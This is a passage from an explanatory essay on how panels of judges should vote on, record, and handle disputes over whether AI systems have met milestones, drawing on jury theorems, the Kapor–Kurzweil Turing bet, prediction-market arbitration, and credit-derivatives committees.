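Even so, a biased judge's verdict can be very informative when it goes against the bias. Suppose a developer would say yes 95 per cent of the time if its system had the capability and 60 per cent if it didn't. Starting from even odds, its yes raises the probability that the system has the capability to only 61 per cent. If a rival would say yes 60 per cent of the time to a capable system and 5 per cent to an incapable one, its yes raises the probability to 92 per cent. This is why Litt's concession of his mathematics wager is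 convincing.

A balanced panel is meant to use such people without relying on one side's goodwill. In commercial arbitration, each party often appoints one member, and those two choose a neutral chair. Each party gets a member who understands its case, and neither can easily claim that the panel ignored it. But if the two appointees always support the side that chose them, the chair makes every decision alone, so the chair still needs strict rules on conflicts of interest.

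Balancing judges' biases also works only if those biases are opposed. OpenAI and Microsoft wanted different answers about the revenue share, so appointees from each would have had a reason to check the other's claims. But both companies could gain if investors believed that AGI had arrived. Five experts from five competing laboratories might look balanced and still share an interest in making AI seem more capable than it is.

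Party-appointed judges therefore suit a private bet or contract, where everyone affected has appointed a judge or agreed to the arrangement. Marcus and Brundage's version is simpler. Both men must accept every judge, so either can exclude anyone he considers an advocate for the other side. A regulator's milestone affects people who had no part in choosing the panel, so someone independent of both developers and their critics should appoint the judges. Both groups should still be able to object to a proposed judge and give evidence.

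## Panels and majority votes

Judges with no stake in the outcome can still disagree, so a panel needs a rule for turning their votes into a verdict. Few AI milestones have voting rules as detailed as those of the Kapor–Kurzweil wager. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet that no computer would pass a Turing test by 2029, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet that one would. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) gives their reasons and the stakes of $20,000, which goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

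Kurzweil argues that written language can express the whole range of human thought, so a machine needs human-level intelligence to pass with a competent judge. Kapor argues that people learn mainly from physical experience, much of which nobody has written down. He expects a machine that learned from books to fail against "a smart judge bent on exposing it". Both arguments depend on having good judges.

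Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, gives the rules for his bet with Kapor. A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each serve on it or send a substitute, and those two members choose a third with a "middle ground" position. If they can't agree, the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, chooses. The committee then picks three judges and three human participants whom the judges don't know. The judges need no expertise under the rules, even though much depends on them. Neither the judges nor the participants may use machine intelligence to enhance their own, which today would presumably rule out asking a chatbot for help.

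Each judge exchanges text messages with the computer and the three people for two hours each, which makes 24 hours of interviews in total. The judge then marks each of the four as human or machine and ranks them from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer has to meet two conditions:

- at least two of the three judges mark it as human
- its median rank is at least as high as the median ranks of two or more of the three people.

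Even a computer that imitates people perfectly would often fail the ranking condition. The judges could only guess, so every ranking would be equally likely. If the median ranks never tied, the computer would finish in the top two of four half the time. Ties raise its chance to exactly 9/16, or about 56 per cent, and a real person in its place would do no better.

If each judge marks only the lowest-ranked candidate as a machine, any computer that meets the ranking condition also meets the other condition, so the chance of meeting both is still 56 per cent. But the rules don't limit how many candidates a judge may mark as machines, so a very suspicious judge could fail all four.

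The rules also require at least three trials in each session without specifying how to combine the results. If the trials are independent, a perfect imitator has a 92 per cent chance of passing at least one of three, a 59 per cent chance of passing at least two and an 18 per cent chance of passing all three. The committee is allowed to write more detailed procedures, so it could fill this gap. Its choice could easily decide the bet, so it should choose before anyone knows how the computer did.

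Requiring the computer to match only one of the three people in median rank would remove most of the risk that a perfect imitator fails through bad luck. A perfect imitator would then pass a single trial 83 per cent of the time, and at least two of three trials 92 per cent of the time. A machine that two judges ranked last would still fail. The change would also make the test easier for imperfect imitators, so Kapor would have good reason to object to it now.

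The Long Now Foundation doesn't appear to have announced a winner of the wager. In October 2025, the combined estimate of forecasters answering Barnett's (2020) Metaculus question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, gave Kurzweil an 85 per cent chance of winning. Traders on Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* had put his chances at 60 per cent that July. The Manifold market resolves only when the foundation announces a winner, so GPT-4.5's success in five-minute tests isn't enough to resolve it.

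### What a majority adds

The case for using several judges goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, who published the first jury theorem in 1785. Suppose three judges vote independently and each is right with probability p. All three are right with probability p³, and exactly two are right with probability 3p²(1 − p). The majority is therefore right with probability

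p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³.

If each judge is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority of a three-judge panel is right 78 per cent of the time, and the majority of a five-judge panel 84 per cent. Condorcet showed that this probability keeps rising towards certainty as the panel grows.

If judges are wrong more often than right, a majority vote is less accurate than a single judge. When each judge is right 40 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right only 35 per cent of the time. This can happen with real judges if they all look for the wrong clues. When GPT-4.5 played a persona, participants identified the human only 27 per cent of the time. A majority of three such judges, voting independently, would be right 18 per cent of the time.

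Adding judges who are right more often than not can also make a panel less accurate, if they are right less often than the existing members. With three judges who are each right 80 per cent of the time, the majority is right 90 per cent of the time. Adding two judges who are each right 60 per cent of the time lowers this to 87 per cent.

In principle, the panel could give better judges more weight. Dietrich and Spiekermann explain in *Jury theorems* that the best rule for independent judges weights each vote by the judge's competence. With the ideal weights, one judge who was right 90 per cent of the time would outvote five who were right 60 per cent of the time. But somebody would have to measure the judges' competence on similar cases with known answers, and both sides would argue about the measurements. Equal votes are simpler, and they work well if the organisers set a high minimum standard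 for every judge.

All of this assumes there is a right answer. Whether an AI cited a non-existent case in a legal brief is a question of fact, so adding good judges makes the panel more likely to get it right. If "Oscar-calibre" means whatever the judges think it means, there may be no fact for the majority to be right about. A larger panel then gives a more stable measure of opinion, which can settle a bet, but it doesn't make the criterion any less vague.

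### When judges make the same mistakes

Real judges rarely make independent mistakes, even when they vote in secret and never speak to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists several reasons: judges may see the same evidence, share the same concepts and methods, or sit in the same uncomfortably hot room. Anything that misleads one judge is then likely to mislead the others.

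Suppose a developer supplies the logs for a test. In five cases out of six the logs are accurate, and each judge has an 80 per cent chance of being right. In the sixth the logs omit an important intervention, and each judge has only a 20 per cent chance. A single judge is therefore right 70 per cent of the time. A majority of three judges is right 76 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent if their errors were independent. For five judges, the figures are 79 and 84 per cent. Adding more judges can't raise the panel's accuracy above 83 per cent, because a large panel is nearly always wrong when the logs are incomplete.

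At that point, better evidence helps more than additional judges. The organisers could send an observer to the test, or give one judge the raw recordings and another the developer's summary. Choosing judges with different training also helps, because five machine-learning researchers may all miss a fault in a floor plan that an architect would notice at once.

Influence between judges causes a similar problem. In one model that Dietrich and Spiekermann describe, each judge copies an opinion leader with a fixed probability and otherwise votes independently. If everyone is right 70 per cent of the time and the other judges copy the leader half the time, a panel of three is right 72 per cent of the time and a panel of five 73 per cent. The five judges are then hardly better than the leader alone. A very large panel becomes almost certain to be right only if the probability of copying is below

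1 − 1 ÷ (2p),

which is 29 per cent when p is 70 per cent. Above that level, the panel is right when the leader is right and wrong when the leader is wrong.

Banning discussion for this reason would be a mistake. One bathroom design in the Remote Labor Index had a good-looking picture but a malformed 3D model. If only one of five judges opened the model, a vote without discussion would probably be four to one for the wrong answer. If that judge showed the others the file, all five would vote correctly. The judges' errors would no longer be independent, but there would be fewer of them.

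Dietrich and Spiekermann make this point more formally. Discussion spreads evidence, and once every judge has the same evidence, it is part of the problem the whole panel faces. The value of sharing it then depends on whether it makes each judge more likely to be right. Panel members should therefore exchange evidence before the final vote without simply adopting the most senior member's opinion. Separate first votes help because each judge has to form an opinion before hearing anyone else's.

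### Voting on the criteria or on the verdict

When a milestone has several required criteria, the panel can vote on each criterion and work out the verdict from the results, or it can vote directly on whether the AI reached the milestone. The two methods can give opposite verdicts even when no judge changes their mind.

A majority vote on each part of a question can contradict a majority vote on the whole, which legal scholars call the doctrinal paradox. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) gives the standard example, which Kornhauser and Sager published in 1986. A defendant is liable for breach of contract if he had a duty not to do something and did it. One judge thinks both parts are true, another thinks he had the duty but didn't do it, and the third thinks he did it but had no duty. Each part gets two votes out of three, so a court that votes on the parts finds him liable.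 A court that votes on the verdict finds him not liable, because only one judge thinks both parts are true.

With three criteria, the conflict can be even sharper. Suppose the milestone is organising a children's party, and the AI must handle the invitations, keep to the budget and get no human help.

| | Handled the invitations | Kept to the budget | Got no human help | Milestone reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
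| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Every criterion wins two to one, yet all three judges think the AI fell short.

A k-of-n rule can produce the conflict in both directions. Marcus and Brundage's bet requires eight tasks out of ten. With three judges, eight tasks could each pass by two votes to one even if no judge accepted more than six. Brundage would then win a task-by-task count even though every judge thought Marcus had won. In the other direction, suppose the first judge rejects only tasks 1 and 2, the second only 1 and 3, and the third only 2 and 3. Each judge accepts eight tasks and thinks Brundage has won, but tasks 1, 2 and 3 each fail by two votes to one, so only seven pass. The bet gives its panel broad discretion, so the judges should choose a method before they look at any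 evidence.

No clever voting rule avoids the problem altogether. In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no rule can meet all of the following conditions when the questions are logically connected in this way. The rule must

- accept any consistent set of opinions from each judge
- always produce a complete and consistent set of answers
- treat all judges equally
- decide every question in the same way, using only the votes on that question.

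Voting on the criteria gives up the last condition, because the panel derives the verdict from its votes on the criteria instead of voting on the verdict itself. For a milestone, this condition seems the easiest to give up, because the milestone's author has already said that the verdict should follow from the criteria.

Whether judges vote on each criterion or on the overall verdict also affects accuracy. Suppose three judges each have an 80 per cent chance of being right about each of three criteria, and all their errors are independent. If the AI really met every criterion, the panel gives a false fail 28 per cent of the time when it votes on the criteria and 48 per cent when it votes on the verdict. The verdict vote fails more often because each judge must be right about all three criteria to say yes, and the chance of that is only 51 per cent. If the AI really missed exactly one criterion,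 the false-pass rates are about 8 per cent for voting on the criteria and 4 per cent for voting on the verdict. Voting on the criteria therefore avoids many false fails but allows a few more false passes.

Research on voting mostly supports voting on the criteria rather than on the verdict. *Voting procedures for complex collective decisions* finds that voting on the criteria is clearly better if the group wants to reach the truth for the right reasons. If only the final answer matters, voting on the verdict is sometimes, but not usually, more reliable. Hartmann and Sprenger (2012) also favour voting on the criteria when a group has to get both the decision and the reasons right.

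For most milestones, the reasons behind the verdict matter. A developer that fails wants to know which criterion it missed, and anyone challenging the verdict needs to know which finding to dispute. Judges should therefore vote on each criterion, and those votes should decide the verdict. Each judge should also record their own overall verdict. If the majority of these overall verdicts differs from the result of the criterion votes, as in the party example, the judges should discuss the close criteria again before a final vote.

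Voting on criteria does let judges cheat. List points out that the third judge in the contract case could get the verdict he prefers by pretending to believe that the defendant didn't do it. In the party example, Judge 1 thinks that the AI kept to the budget but fell short because it had help. By falsely voting "no" on the budget, Judge 1 could make the panel's verdict match that opinion. The receipts would make such a vote hard to defend if Judge 1 had to explain it in writing.

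### How many votes for a yes

A simple majority vote treats wrongly declaring a milestone met the same as wrongly declaring it unmet. Dietrich and Spiekermann note that it is the best rule when the judges are equally competent and there is no asymmetry between the two answers. Milestones often have an asymmetry, because one mistake does more harm than the other.

Suppose five independent judges each have a 20 per cent chance of wrongly saying yes when the capability is absent and the same chance of wrongly saying no when it is present. The last column of the table assumes that, before the vote, the capability was equally likely to be present or absent.

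| Votes needed for a yes | False passes | False fails | Chance of the capability after exactly this many yes votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 67% | 0.03% | 1.5% |
| 2 of 5 | 26% | 0.7% | 20% |
| 3 of 5 | 6% | 6% | 80% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 26% | 98% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 67% | 99.9% |

A judge is four times as likely to say yes when the system has the capability as when it doesn't, so each yes multiplies the odds that the system has it by four, and each no divides them by four. Starting from even odds, a vote of three to two in favour therefore leaves odds of four to one, or a probability of 80 per cent.

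With these figures, a drafter can set the number of votes required according to how serious a mistake would be. A safety duty that should start whenever the chance of the capability is above 5 per cent needs at least two yes votes out of five. For a contract that ends a partner's rights only when the chance is above 80 per cent, a vote of three to two just reaches that threshold, so the contract should require four yes votes.

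A threshold below half is often sensible when the vote triggers a precaution. If two of five competent judges think a model can do something dangerous, a regulator has good reason to order more tests, though a permanent ban would be much harder to justify on the same vote.

Unanimity is a poor default because it lets one mistaken or stubborn judge block a yes. In the table, it wrongly fails two out of three capable systems. It also gives much weaker protection against false passes when the judges share their evidence. If five independent judges are each wrong 30 per cent of the time, all five wrongly say yes about 0.2 per cent of the time. With the developer's logs from the earlier example, each judge is still wrong 30 per cent of the time on average, but the logs can mislead all five at once, so all five wrongly say yes about 5.5 per cent of the time.

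Raising the vote threshold for each criterion also makes a milestone with several criteria very hard to pass. Suppose the five judges in the table vote on three criteria, all of which the AI met. The panel accepts all three 84 per cent of the time under simple majority, but only 40 per cent of the time if each criterion needs four votes. However, the higher threshold reduces the chance of wrongly passing an AI that missed one criterion from about 5 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

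Supermajorities can at least prevent the worst form of the doctrinal paradox, in which the panel says yes to a milestone that every judge thinks the AI missed. Applied to a milestone with m required criteria, List's general condition is that each criterion must win more than m ÷ (m + 1) of the votes. With three criteria, each needs more than 75 per cent, so four votes out of five are enough. Each criterion then has at most one judge against it, so at least two of the five judges must have accepted all three. With ten criteria, each needs more than about 91 per cent, which means unanimity for a panel of any ordinary size.

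List also warns that supermajority rules risk a stalemate. If both yes and no need four votes out of five, a three-to-two vote produces no verdict, and a bet with that rule might never pay out. Whoever writes the milestone should require a supermajority for only one answer and make the other the default. For example, if the answer is no unless four judges say yes, every vote produces a verdict.

### How often graders agree

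A panel's organisers usually don't know how often their judges are right, but they can measure how often the judges agree. If two independent judges are each right with probability p, whichever answer is correct, they give the same answer with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

Two independent judges who are each right 70 per cent of the time agree on 58 per cent of cases. Their agreement rises to 68 per cent if each is right 80 per cent of the time, and to 82 per cent if each is right 90 per cent of the time. Five judges who are each right 90 per cent of the time are unanimous in only 59 per cent of cases, so an occasional dissent does not mean the panel is bad.

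Before the real test, the organisers can have the judges separately grade 50 or 100 old pieces of AI work, then apply this formula to how often each pair agrees. If agreement is 68 per cent, each judge is probably right no more than about 80 per cent of the time. The true figure could be lower, because judges who share a mistake also agree.

Agreement can be high simply because nearly all the answers are the same. The Remote Labor Index gives an example from 2026, although it compares people with an automated judge rather than with each other. People accepted GPT-5.5's work on 15 of the 240 projects, and the automated judge accepted it on 43. They must therefore have disagreed on at least 28 projects, so they agreed on at most 88 per cent. A judge that rejected every project without looking would have agreed with the people on 94 per cent.

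Statisticians deal with this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In this example, two graders who accepted 15 and 43 projects at random would agree 78 per cent of the time. Even if the real graders agreed as often as those totals allow, kappa would be only about 0.47. A judge that rejects everything gets a kappa of 0.

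The organisers of a milestone should report separately how often the judges agree on each criterion. If architects almost always agree about whether a file opens but often disagree about whether a client would accept the design, an average across both criteria would hide the disagreement. With separate figures, the author can find and rewrite the second criterion, perhaps by specifying the faults that make a design unacceptable. If the judges still disagree, the author may have to drop the criterion or accept that its result will depend partly on who sits on the panel.

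### Casting and recording the votes

The judges should cast their first votes before any discussion. Each one reads the evidence, writes a yes or no and a short reason for every criterion, and sends them to a clerk, who opens all the votes together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, secret voting stops one vote from influencing another, but it can't remove errors that come from shared evidence. The judges can then concentrate on the criteria they disagreed on.

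The judges then discuss the evidence and vote again, and the second vote decides. The panel should keep the votes and reasons from both rounds. If three judges move from no to yes and all mention a log entry they had overlooked, the discussion probably improved the verdict. If they all move after the chair speaks and give no new reason, anyone challenging the verdict has a fair complaint.

The panel's rules should state how abstentions count, because this can decide the result. Suppose two of five judges vote yes, one votes no and two abstain. Yes wins if only the votes cast count, but loses if it needs a majority of the whole panel. A judge who doesn't understand a proof should be able to abstain on that criterion. But if the milestone requires a demonstration, a judge who understands the evidence and finds it insufficient should vote no, because the developer hasn't demonstrated the capability.

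The simplest approach is to require a fixed number of yes votes, such as three, however many judges take part. An abstention then has the same effect as a no. This is a poor rule for a safety duty, because the developer would escape the duty if confused judges abstained. The milestone could instead require three no votes to lift the duty.

An odd number of judges prevents most ties, but a panel of five can still tie if one judge falls ill. A default answer for ties works better than giving the chair a second vote, as some committees do, because a second vote makes one person's errors count twice. If the milestone requires a demonstration, a tie should count as a no because the developer hasn't shown enough. If a yes would start extra safety testing, a tie should count as a yes.

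Even with a default, the rules should set a minimum number of voting judges for each criterion and provide for a substitute if too few remain. If only one judge votes, the result is just that judge's opinion, and the calculations for five judges no longer apply. A substitute who joins after the first votes should read the evidence and vote before seeing what the others wrote.

The published verdict should give the vote on every criterion, the majority's reasons and any dissent. If a milestone decides a large payment, judges may want to keep their names off individual votes to avoid pressure from the parties. That is reasonable as long as readers can still see the count and the reasons.

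Dissents are especially useful because they show what kind of disagreement the panel had. A dissenting judge might write that an engineer restarted the system at 2.14 p.m. and cite the log. Anyone with access to the log can check that claim, and if it is true, the majority may have made a mistake. Another judge might accept the same facts but write that restarting a frozen computer isn't "human help". More evidence won't settle that disagreement, because the wording of the criterion doesn't make clear whether a restart counts.

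## Disputes, appeals and changes to the rules

Whoever loses a close vote may want to challenge it, and the right way to handle the challenge depends on its grounds. For example, a panel might rule that an AI failed to organise a children's party because it had human help.

If the developer disputes a fact, such as whether an engineer restarted the system at 2.14 p.m., the same panel can check the log and vote again. In a dispute over what a rule means, such as whether a restart counts as human help, someone has to choose an interpretation, preferably someone who doesn't gain from either one.

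A misconduct complaint is about the people involved. Someone might complain, for example, that a judge hid shares in a rival company. The panel shouldn't investigate itself, as ARC Prize's board might have to if a developer accused its staff of bias. An investigator needs the power to question people and cancel a vote.

Something may also happen that the rules don't cover. If the caterer goes bankrupt on the morning of the party, neither the log nor the criteria determine whether the AI should get another try. Either somebody needs the authority to write a new rule, or the milestone needs a default answer for such cases.

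Nobody designed the procedures in the table for AGI milestones, but each has features worth copying.

| | Metaculus | Polymarket, using UMA | Credit-event committees | Three-member arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Administrators, or a named council for important questions | Anyone who holds UMA tokens | Banks and investment funds, then three independent people if the vote is split | Often one arbitrator chosen by each side and a neutral chair |
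| Vote needed | No set vote | A majority of tokens | 80 per cent for certain decisions | Usually two of three |
| Time | Whenever the evidence is conclusive | About two hours, or four to six days if disputed | Often under 30 days, sometimes several months | Usually many months |
| Cost | No charge to forecasters | The loser of a challenge forfeits a bond, typically $750 | Each camp prepares submissions if there is a review | The parties pay the arbitrators and their own lawyers |
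| Reopening | Administrators may correct an error | None after a proposal is accepted | A review's decision is binding | A court may annul the award on limited grounds |

Metaculus administrators follow the written resolution criteria, which override any background text. If nobody can establish what happened, perhaps because reports conflict, they resolve the question as Ambiguous instead of yes or no. If the facts are clear but the criteria don't cover them, they annul the question. Ambiguous and annulled questions don't count towards a forecaster's score.

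This works well for quick questions. Metaculus normally rejects any question that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, which isn't long enough to read one party's logs. For its most important questions, it can appoint a Resolution Council of one or more named people with authority to decide. An AGI milestone needs a similar council from the start.

Declining to resolve a question can also create a bias. Metaculus warns against questions that have a clear way to resolve yes but no clear way to resolve no. Suppose the events in 30 of 100 such questions happen and the administrators annul the other 70. Every question that counts then resolves yes, so forecasters do best by predicting yes with near certainty, even though most of the events never happened.

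### When voters have money on the answer

Polymarket is a prediction market that runs on cryptocurrency. Under its published procedure, anyone can propose an answer by posting a bond, and anyone else then has two hours to dispute it by posting the same amount. A dispute leads to a second proposal. If somebody disputes that one too, people submit evidence in an online chat for 24 to 48 hours, and holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA then vote for about two days. Holders with more tokens get more votes. Voters keep their choices secret until everyone has voted, and those who chose the losing answer forfeit some of their tokens.

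The first stage is cheap, fast and enough for most markets. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that only about 1.5 per cent of proposals are disputed. But the window for challenging a proposal is very short, and nobody can do so after the two hours are up. According to Polymarket Guide's *The Market Resolution Process*, which describes how a baseball market settled wrongly, the system's speed depends on somebody being available to dispute a bad proposal.

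The bond is also too small to discourage weak challenges when a lot of money is at stake. A trader who would gain $100,000 from a different answer has a reason to dispute the result even with a 1 per cent chance of success, because the expected gain is $1,000 and the expected loss is about $740. An AGI milestone should require a larger deposit for larger stakes, and return it if the challenge fails but was reasonable. Complaints of misconduct should be free, since someone who knows about a judge's hidden shares may be a junior employee with little money.

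The vote itself is a poor model for an AGI milestone. Its designers expect voters to settle on the truth because it is the obvious answer to coordinate on, much as strangers told to meet in New York might all choose Times Square at noon. Hochgürtel (2026), in *Guessing Is Not Judging*, objects that people seldom start a dispute when the answer is obvious, and that voters can also coordinate on a shared prejudice. A voter who thinks that restarting a computer isn't human help, but expects most of the votes to go the other way, does better by voting against their own opinion.

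Many voters also have a more direct reason to vote dishonestly. The Wall Street Journal investigated them in May 2026 in *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* (Osipovich and Kessler, 2026). *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that at least 60 per cent of active voters had links to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the outcome. UMA is designed to make buying control of a vote cost more than it could earn. But in most disputes the ten largest wallets already held more than half the voting power, so their owners wouldn't need to buy control.

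One prominent voter, known as Scout, admitted voting on markets in which he held positions. He said the only alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". For an AGI milestone, an easy alternative is to let people with a stake submit evidence and arguments but not vote.

A dispute in June 2026 combined several of these problems. Traders had bet on whether Strategy, a company that owns a lot of bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May. Trading on the market exceeded $60 million, according to The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026). Strategy sold 32 bitcoins for about $2.5 million between 26 and 31 May but didn't disclose the sale until 1 June.

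The two sides agreed on those facts but disagreed about how the market should resolve. Traders who had bet on yes said the sale had happened before the deadline, while their opponents said public confirmation had to come before the deadline too. On 1 June Polymarket added a note to the market: "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." Two days later, 98.6 per cent of the voting power went to no, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026).

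Polymarket can't overrule a vote, but its clarifying note decided this one. Its rules forbid clarifications that change a question's fundamental intent. Galaxy Research, which analyses crypto markets, thought this note did so, because the original rules had depended on when the sale took place. The lopsided vote is weak evidence against that view, because once the note appeared, any voter could predict that the majority would follow it.

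An AGI milestone could easily have the same problem. Suppose the deadline is 31 December 2027, a model passes the test on 29 December, and its developer publishes the logs on 10 January. The milestone's author can avoid a dispute by setting one deadline for the performance and a later one for the evidence, such as 31 March.

Careful drafting won't prevent every dispute. In June 2026, traders in a $345 million market disagreed about whether an interim agreement with Iran met the requirement for a "permanent" peace deal (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). A year earlier, traders argued over whether Volodymyr Zelensky's dark jacket and trousers were a suit.

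Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, tested whether AI models could predict such trouble from the rules of 549 disputed Polymarket events and 549 undisputed ones. The best model classified 57 per cent correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers conclude that disputes come mainly from changing facts and conflicting reports, and that wording matters much less. Another explanation is that ambiguity is hard to notice until an awkward case occurs. For example, "suit" seems clear until somebody wears a borderline one. Either way, whoever writes a milestone needs a good procedure for handling disputes as well as good wording.

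The same researchers had AI models search the web and decide 259 disputes. The best model agreed with UMA's voters in 90 per cent of them, but the voters may have been wrong. An AI judge would also be an awkward choice for an AGI milestone, because the company that built it would often have a stake in the verdict.

### A second panel for split votes

Banks and investment funds also judge events that affect their own trades, but they have better safeguards than UMA. A credit default swap is similar to insurance on a loan. The seller pays the buyer if a named company or government has a "credit event", such as failing to pay its debts. Until 2009, each pair of traders had to agree on whether a credit event had happened, and one trader's refusal could delay a chain of other contracts.

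Five regional Determinations Committees now decide for everyone who trades on standard terms. DC Administration Services' *DC Secretary Announces Annual Determinations Committees Outcome* (2026) lists eleven voting members for most regions: eight banks or other dealers and three investment firms. A trader submits a question, and the committee considers it if enough members agree. Certain decisions need 80 per cent of the votes, which is nine when eleven members vote, so three dissenters can block a decision.

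If the vote falls short, the question goes to three independent people with relevant experience. They read and hear arguments for both sides, and must make a binding decision on a fixed timetable. The committees had used this external review only four times by April 2024, according to *Function, Governance and Membership of the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees* (2024), a report that ISDA, the derivatives trade association, commissioned from the law firm Linklaters. Over five years they received 142 questions and answered about 20 per cent within a week and 57 per cent within 30 days.

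The people Linklaters consulted generally thought the committees reached the right answers. But nine of the organisations consulted sat on the committees, as the report acknowledges. The 80 per cent rule makes it hard for one or two members to push through a decision that suits their own trades. It gives much less protection if nearly all members share an interest, as five AI laboratories might when deciding whether AGI has arrived.

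Sending only split votes to new judges is a good idea. Suppose five independent judges are each right 70 per cent of the time, and yes and no are equally likely to be correct beforehand. A unanimous verdict is right about 99 per cent of the time, a four-to-one verdict 93 per cent and a three-to-two verdict only 70 per cent. A fresh panel of three equally good judges is right 78 per cent of the time, so it would be more accurate than the three-to-two verdicts but less accurate than the others.

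Overall accuracy rises from 84 to 87 per cent if the fresh panel decides only the three-to-two cases, but falls to 78 per cent if it decides every case again. This assumes that the new judges' mistakes are independent of the first panel's, which is less likely if they rely on the same incomplete logs. The new panel should therefore be able to ask for evidence that the first one didn't have.

External review can become too expensive and adversarial. In February 2026, the Credit Derivatives Governance Committee (2026), which oversees the process, discussed how to prevent this. Its members considered letting a committee refer a question directly to reviewers with an agreed statement of facts. An AGI panel could do the same when its judges agree about what the system did and disagree only about what a criterion means. The reviewers could then interpret the criterion without having to read the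 system's logs.

The committees have also had trouble with confidential evidence, since they normally rely on public information and some loan documents are private. Members worried that traders without a seat on a committee would know less than those with one. In July 2026 the Credit Derivatives Governance Committee told the committees to draft a procedure for receiving more information, provided that the supplier is allowed to disclose it to the committee or its lawyers. Disclosure to an adviser would also be useful for unreleased AI models, because a developer could show its logs to the panel's technical adviser without giving them to judges who might later work for a competitor.

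Arbitration is more formal. Hochgürtel stresses that arbitrators try to find the best-justified answer, argue with one another and give reasons. The New York Convention, an international treaty, makes their awards enforceable in more than 170 jurisdictions. A losing party can ask a court to annul an award because the arbitrators lacked jurisdiction, treated a party unfairly or violated public policy. A court generally can't annul an award just because the arbitrators misjudged the evidence.

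Arbitration would have suited the AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft, where billions of dollars could depend on a verdict and either company might have refused to accept it. It would make little sense for Marcus and Brundage, because the arbitrators' fees could easily exceed the $22,000 at stake. It also doesn't suit a safety law, which affects people who never agreed to arbitrate, because an award normally binds only the parties to the arbitration.

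But the limit on appeals is useful for almost any milestone. If the judges were nearly unanimous, a challenger should have to identify a serious fault, such as a forged log or a judge with a hidden stake. Otherwise the losing side can keep asking for new judges until it finds some who agree with it.

### Clarifying a rule or moving the bar

When a dispute shows that a rule is badly written, the people running the milestone have to decide whether to change it. Kurzweil's rules for his bet with Kapor allow a change if the rules are inconsistent, unfair or infeasible to carry out, or if they conflict with Turing's aim of identifying human-level intelligence. Kurzweil and Kapor must both agree to the change. If either is unavailable, the bet's three-member committee decides.

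The grounds for changing a rule are very broad, since almost anyone who expects to lose can call a rule unfair. Kurzweil could reasonably call the ranking condition unfair, because a perfect imitator of people would fail it 44 per cent of the time in a single trial. The main protection is that Kapor can refuse a change. That protection weakens if he becomes unavailable, because the rules don't specify how many of the committee's three votes a change needs. If two are enough, the other members could outvote his representative and pass a change that Kapor would have blocked.

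Marcus and Brundage have already amended their bet. The footnote limiting the mathematics task to 20 papers came out of a discussion between Daniel Litt, who had raised concerns about the task, and Ernest Davis, the computer scientist who originally framed it.

Marcus and Brundage describe this amendment as "softening/clarifying". Setting the number of papers makes the task clearer, and excluding proofs that rely on a large body of unformalised work makes it easier, which helps Brundage. Another amendment, which they label a clarification, may have made a task harder. The biographies and obituaries originally had to be engaging and free of obvious fabrications, and now they must also match the length and quality of obituaries in the *New York Times*.

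Neither change seems unfair, because both came long before the deadline and Marcus and Brundage can agree to whatever terms they like. But the amendments are undated, so a reader can't tell exactly when each version was in force. The two should also announce the page limit for extra reading before anyone submits a system, because a 50-page limit could allow proofs that a five-page limit would exclude.

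Trying the old and new wording on past or imagined cases can help distinguish a clarification from a change in the standard. A clarification settles cases on which careful readers disagreed and keeps the same results for clear ones. Suppose the party milestone forbids human help, and the author adds that restarting a frozen computer counts as help. If readers had disagreed about restarts and the change affects nothing else, it is a clarification. If the author instead allows ten minutes of help, the standard has changed, because some systems that had clearly failed would now pass.

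Even a genuine clarification can be unfair if the person writing it already knows whom it will help. Metaculus is more willing to clarify a question that opened recently, because forecasters can update their predictions with little effect on their scores. It also requires stronger evidence for complaints about unclear criteria that are first raised after a question closes. This gives people a reason to report ambiguities before they know which side will benefit.

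People who have made a bet can't usually change their stakes, so any amendment should need both sides' consent. A regulator can't give every developer a veto, but it can publish a draft and invite comments. In either case, changes should apply only to attempts that start after the changes are published. If a supplier freezes its system in May, when the pass mark is 80 per cent, and the organisers raise the mark to 85 in June, the system still needs 80. If an attempt has already exposed an ambiguity, independent reviewers should decide that case under the old wording, and the author can fix the wording for the next attempt.

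Correcting a factual mistake is different from changing the rules. If the answer key for a mathematics test contains a wrong answer, the judges should regrade every attempt, including old ones, because the milestone always required a correct solution.

The credit-event committees keep a good public record of amendments. Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *DC Rules* (2025) lists versions back to March 2009, with dates and summaries of most changes. Since July 2025 the separate governance committee has had power to amend the rules, so the people who decide cases no longer control the rules they apply.

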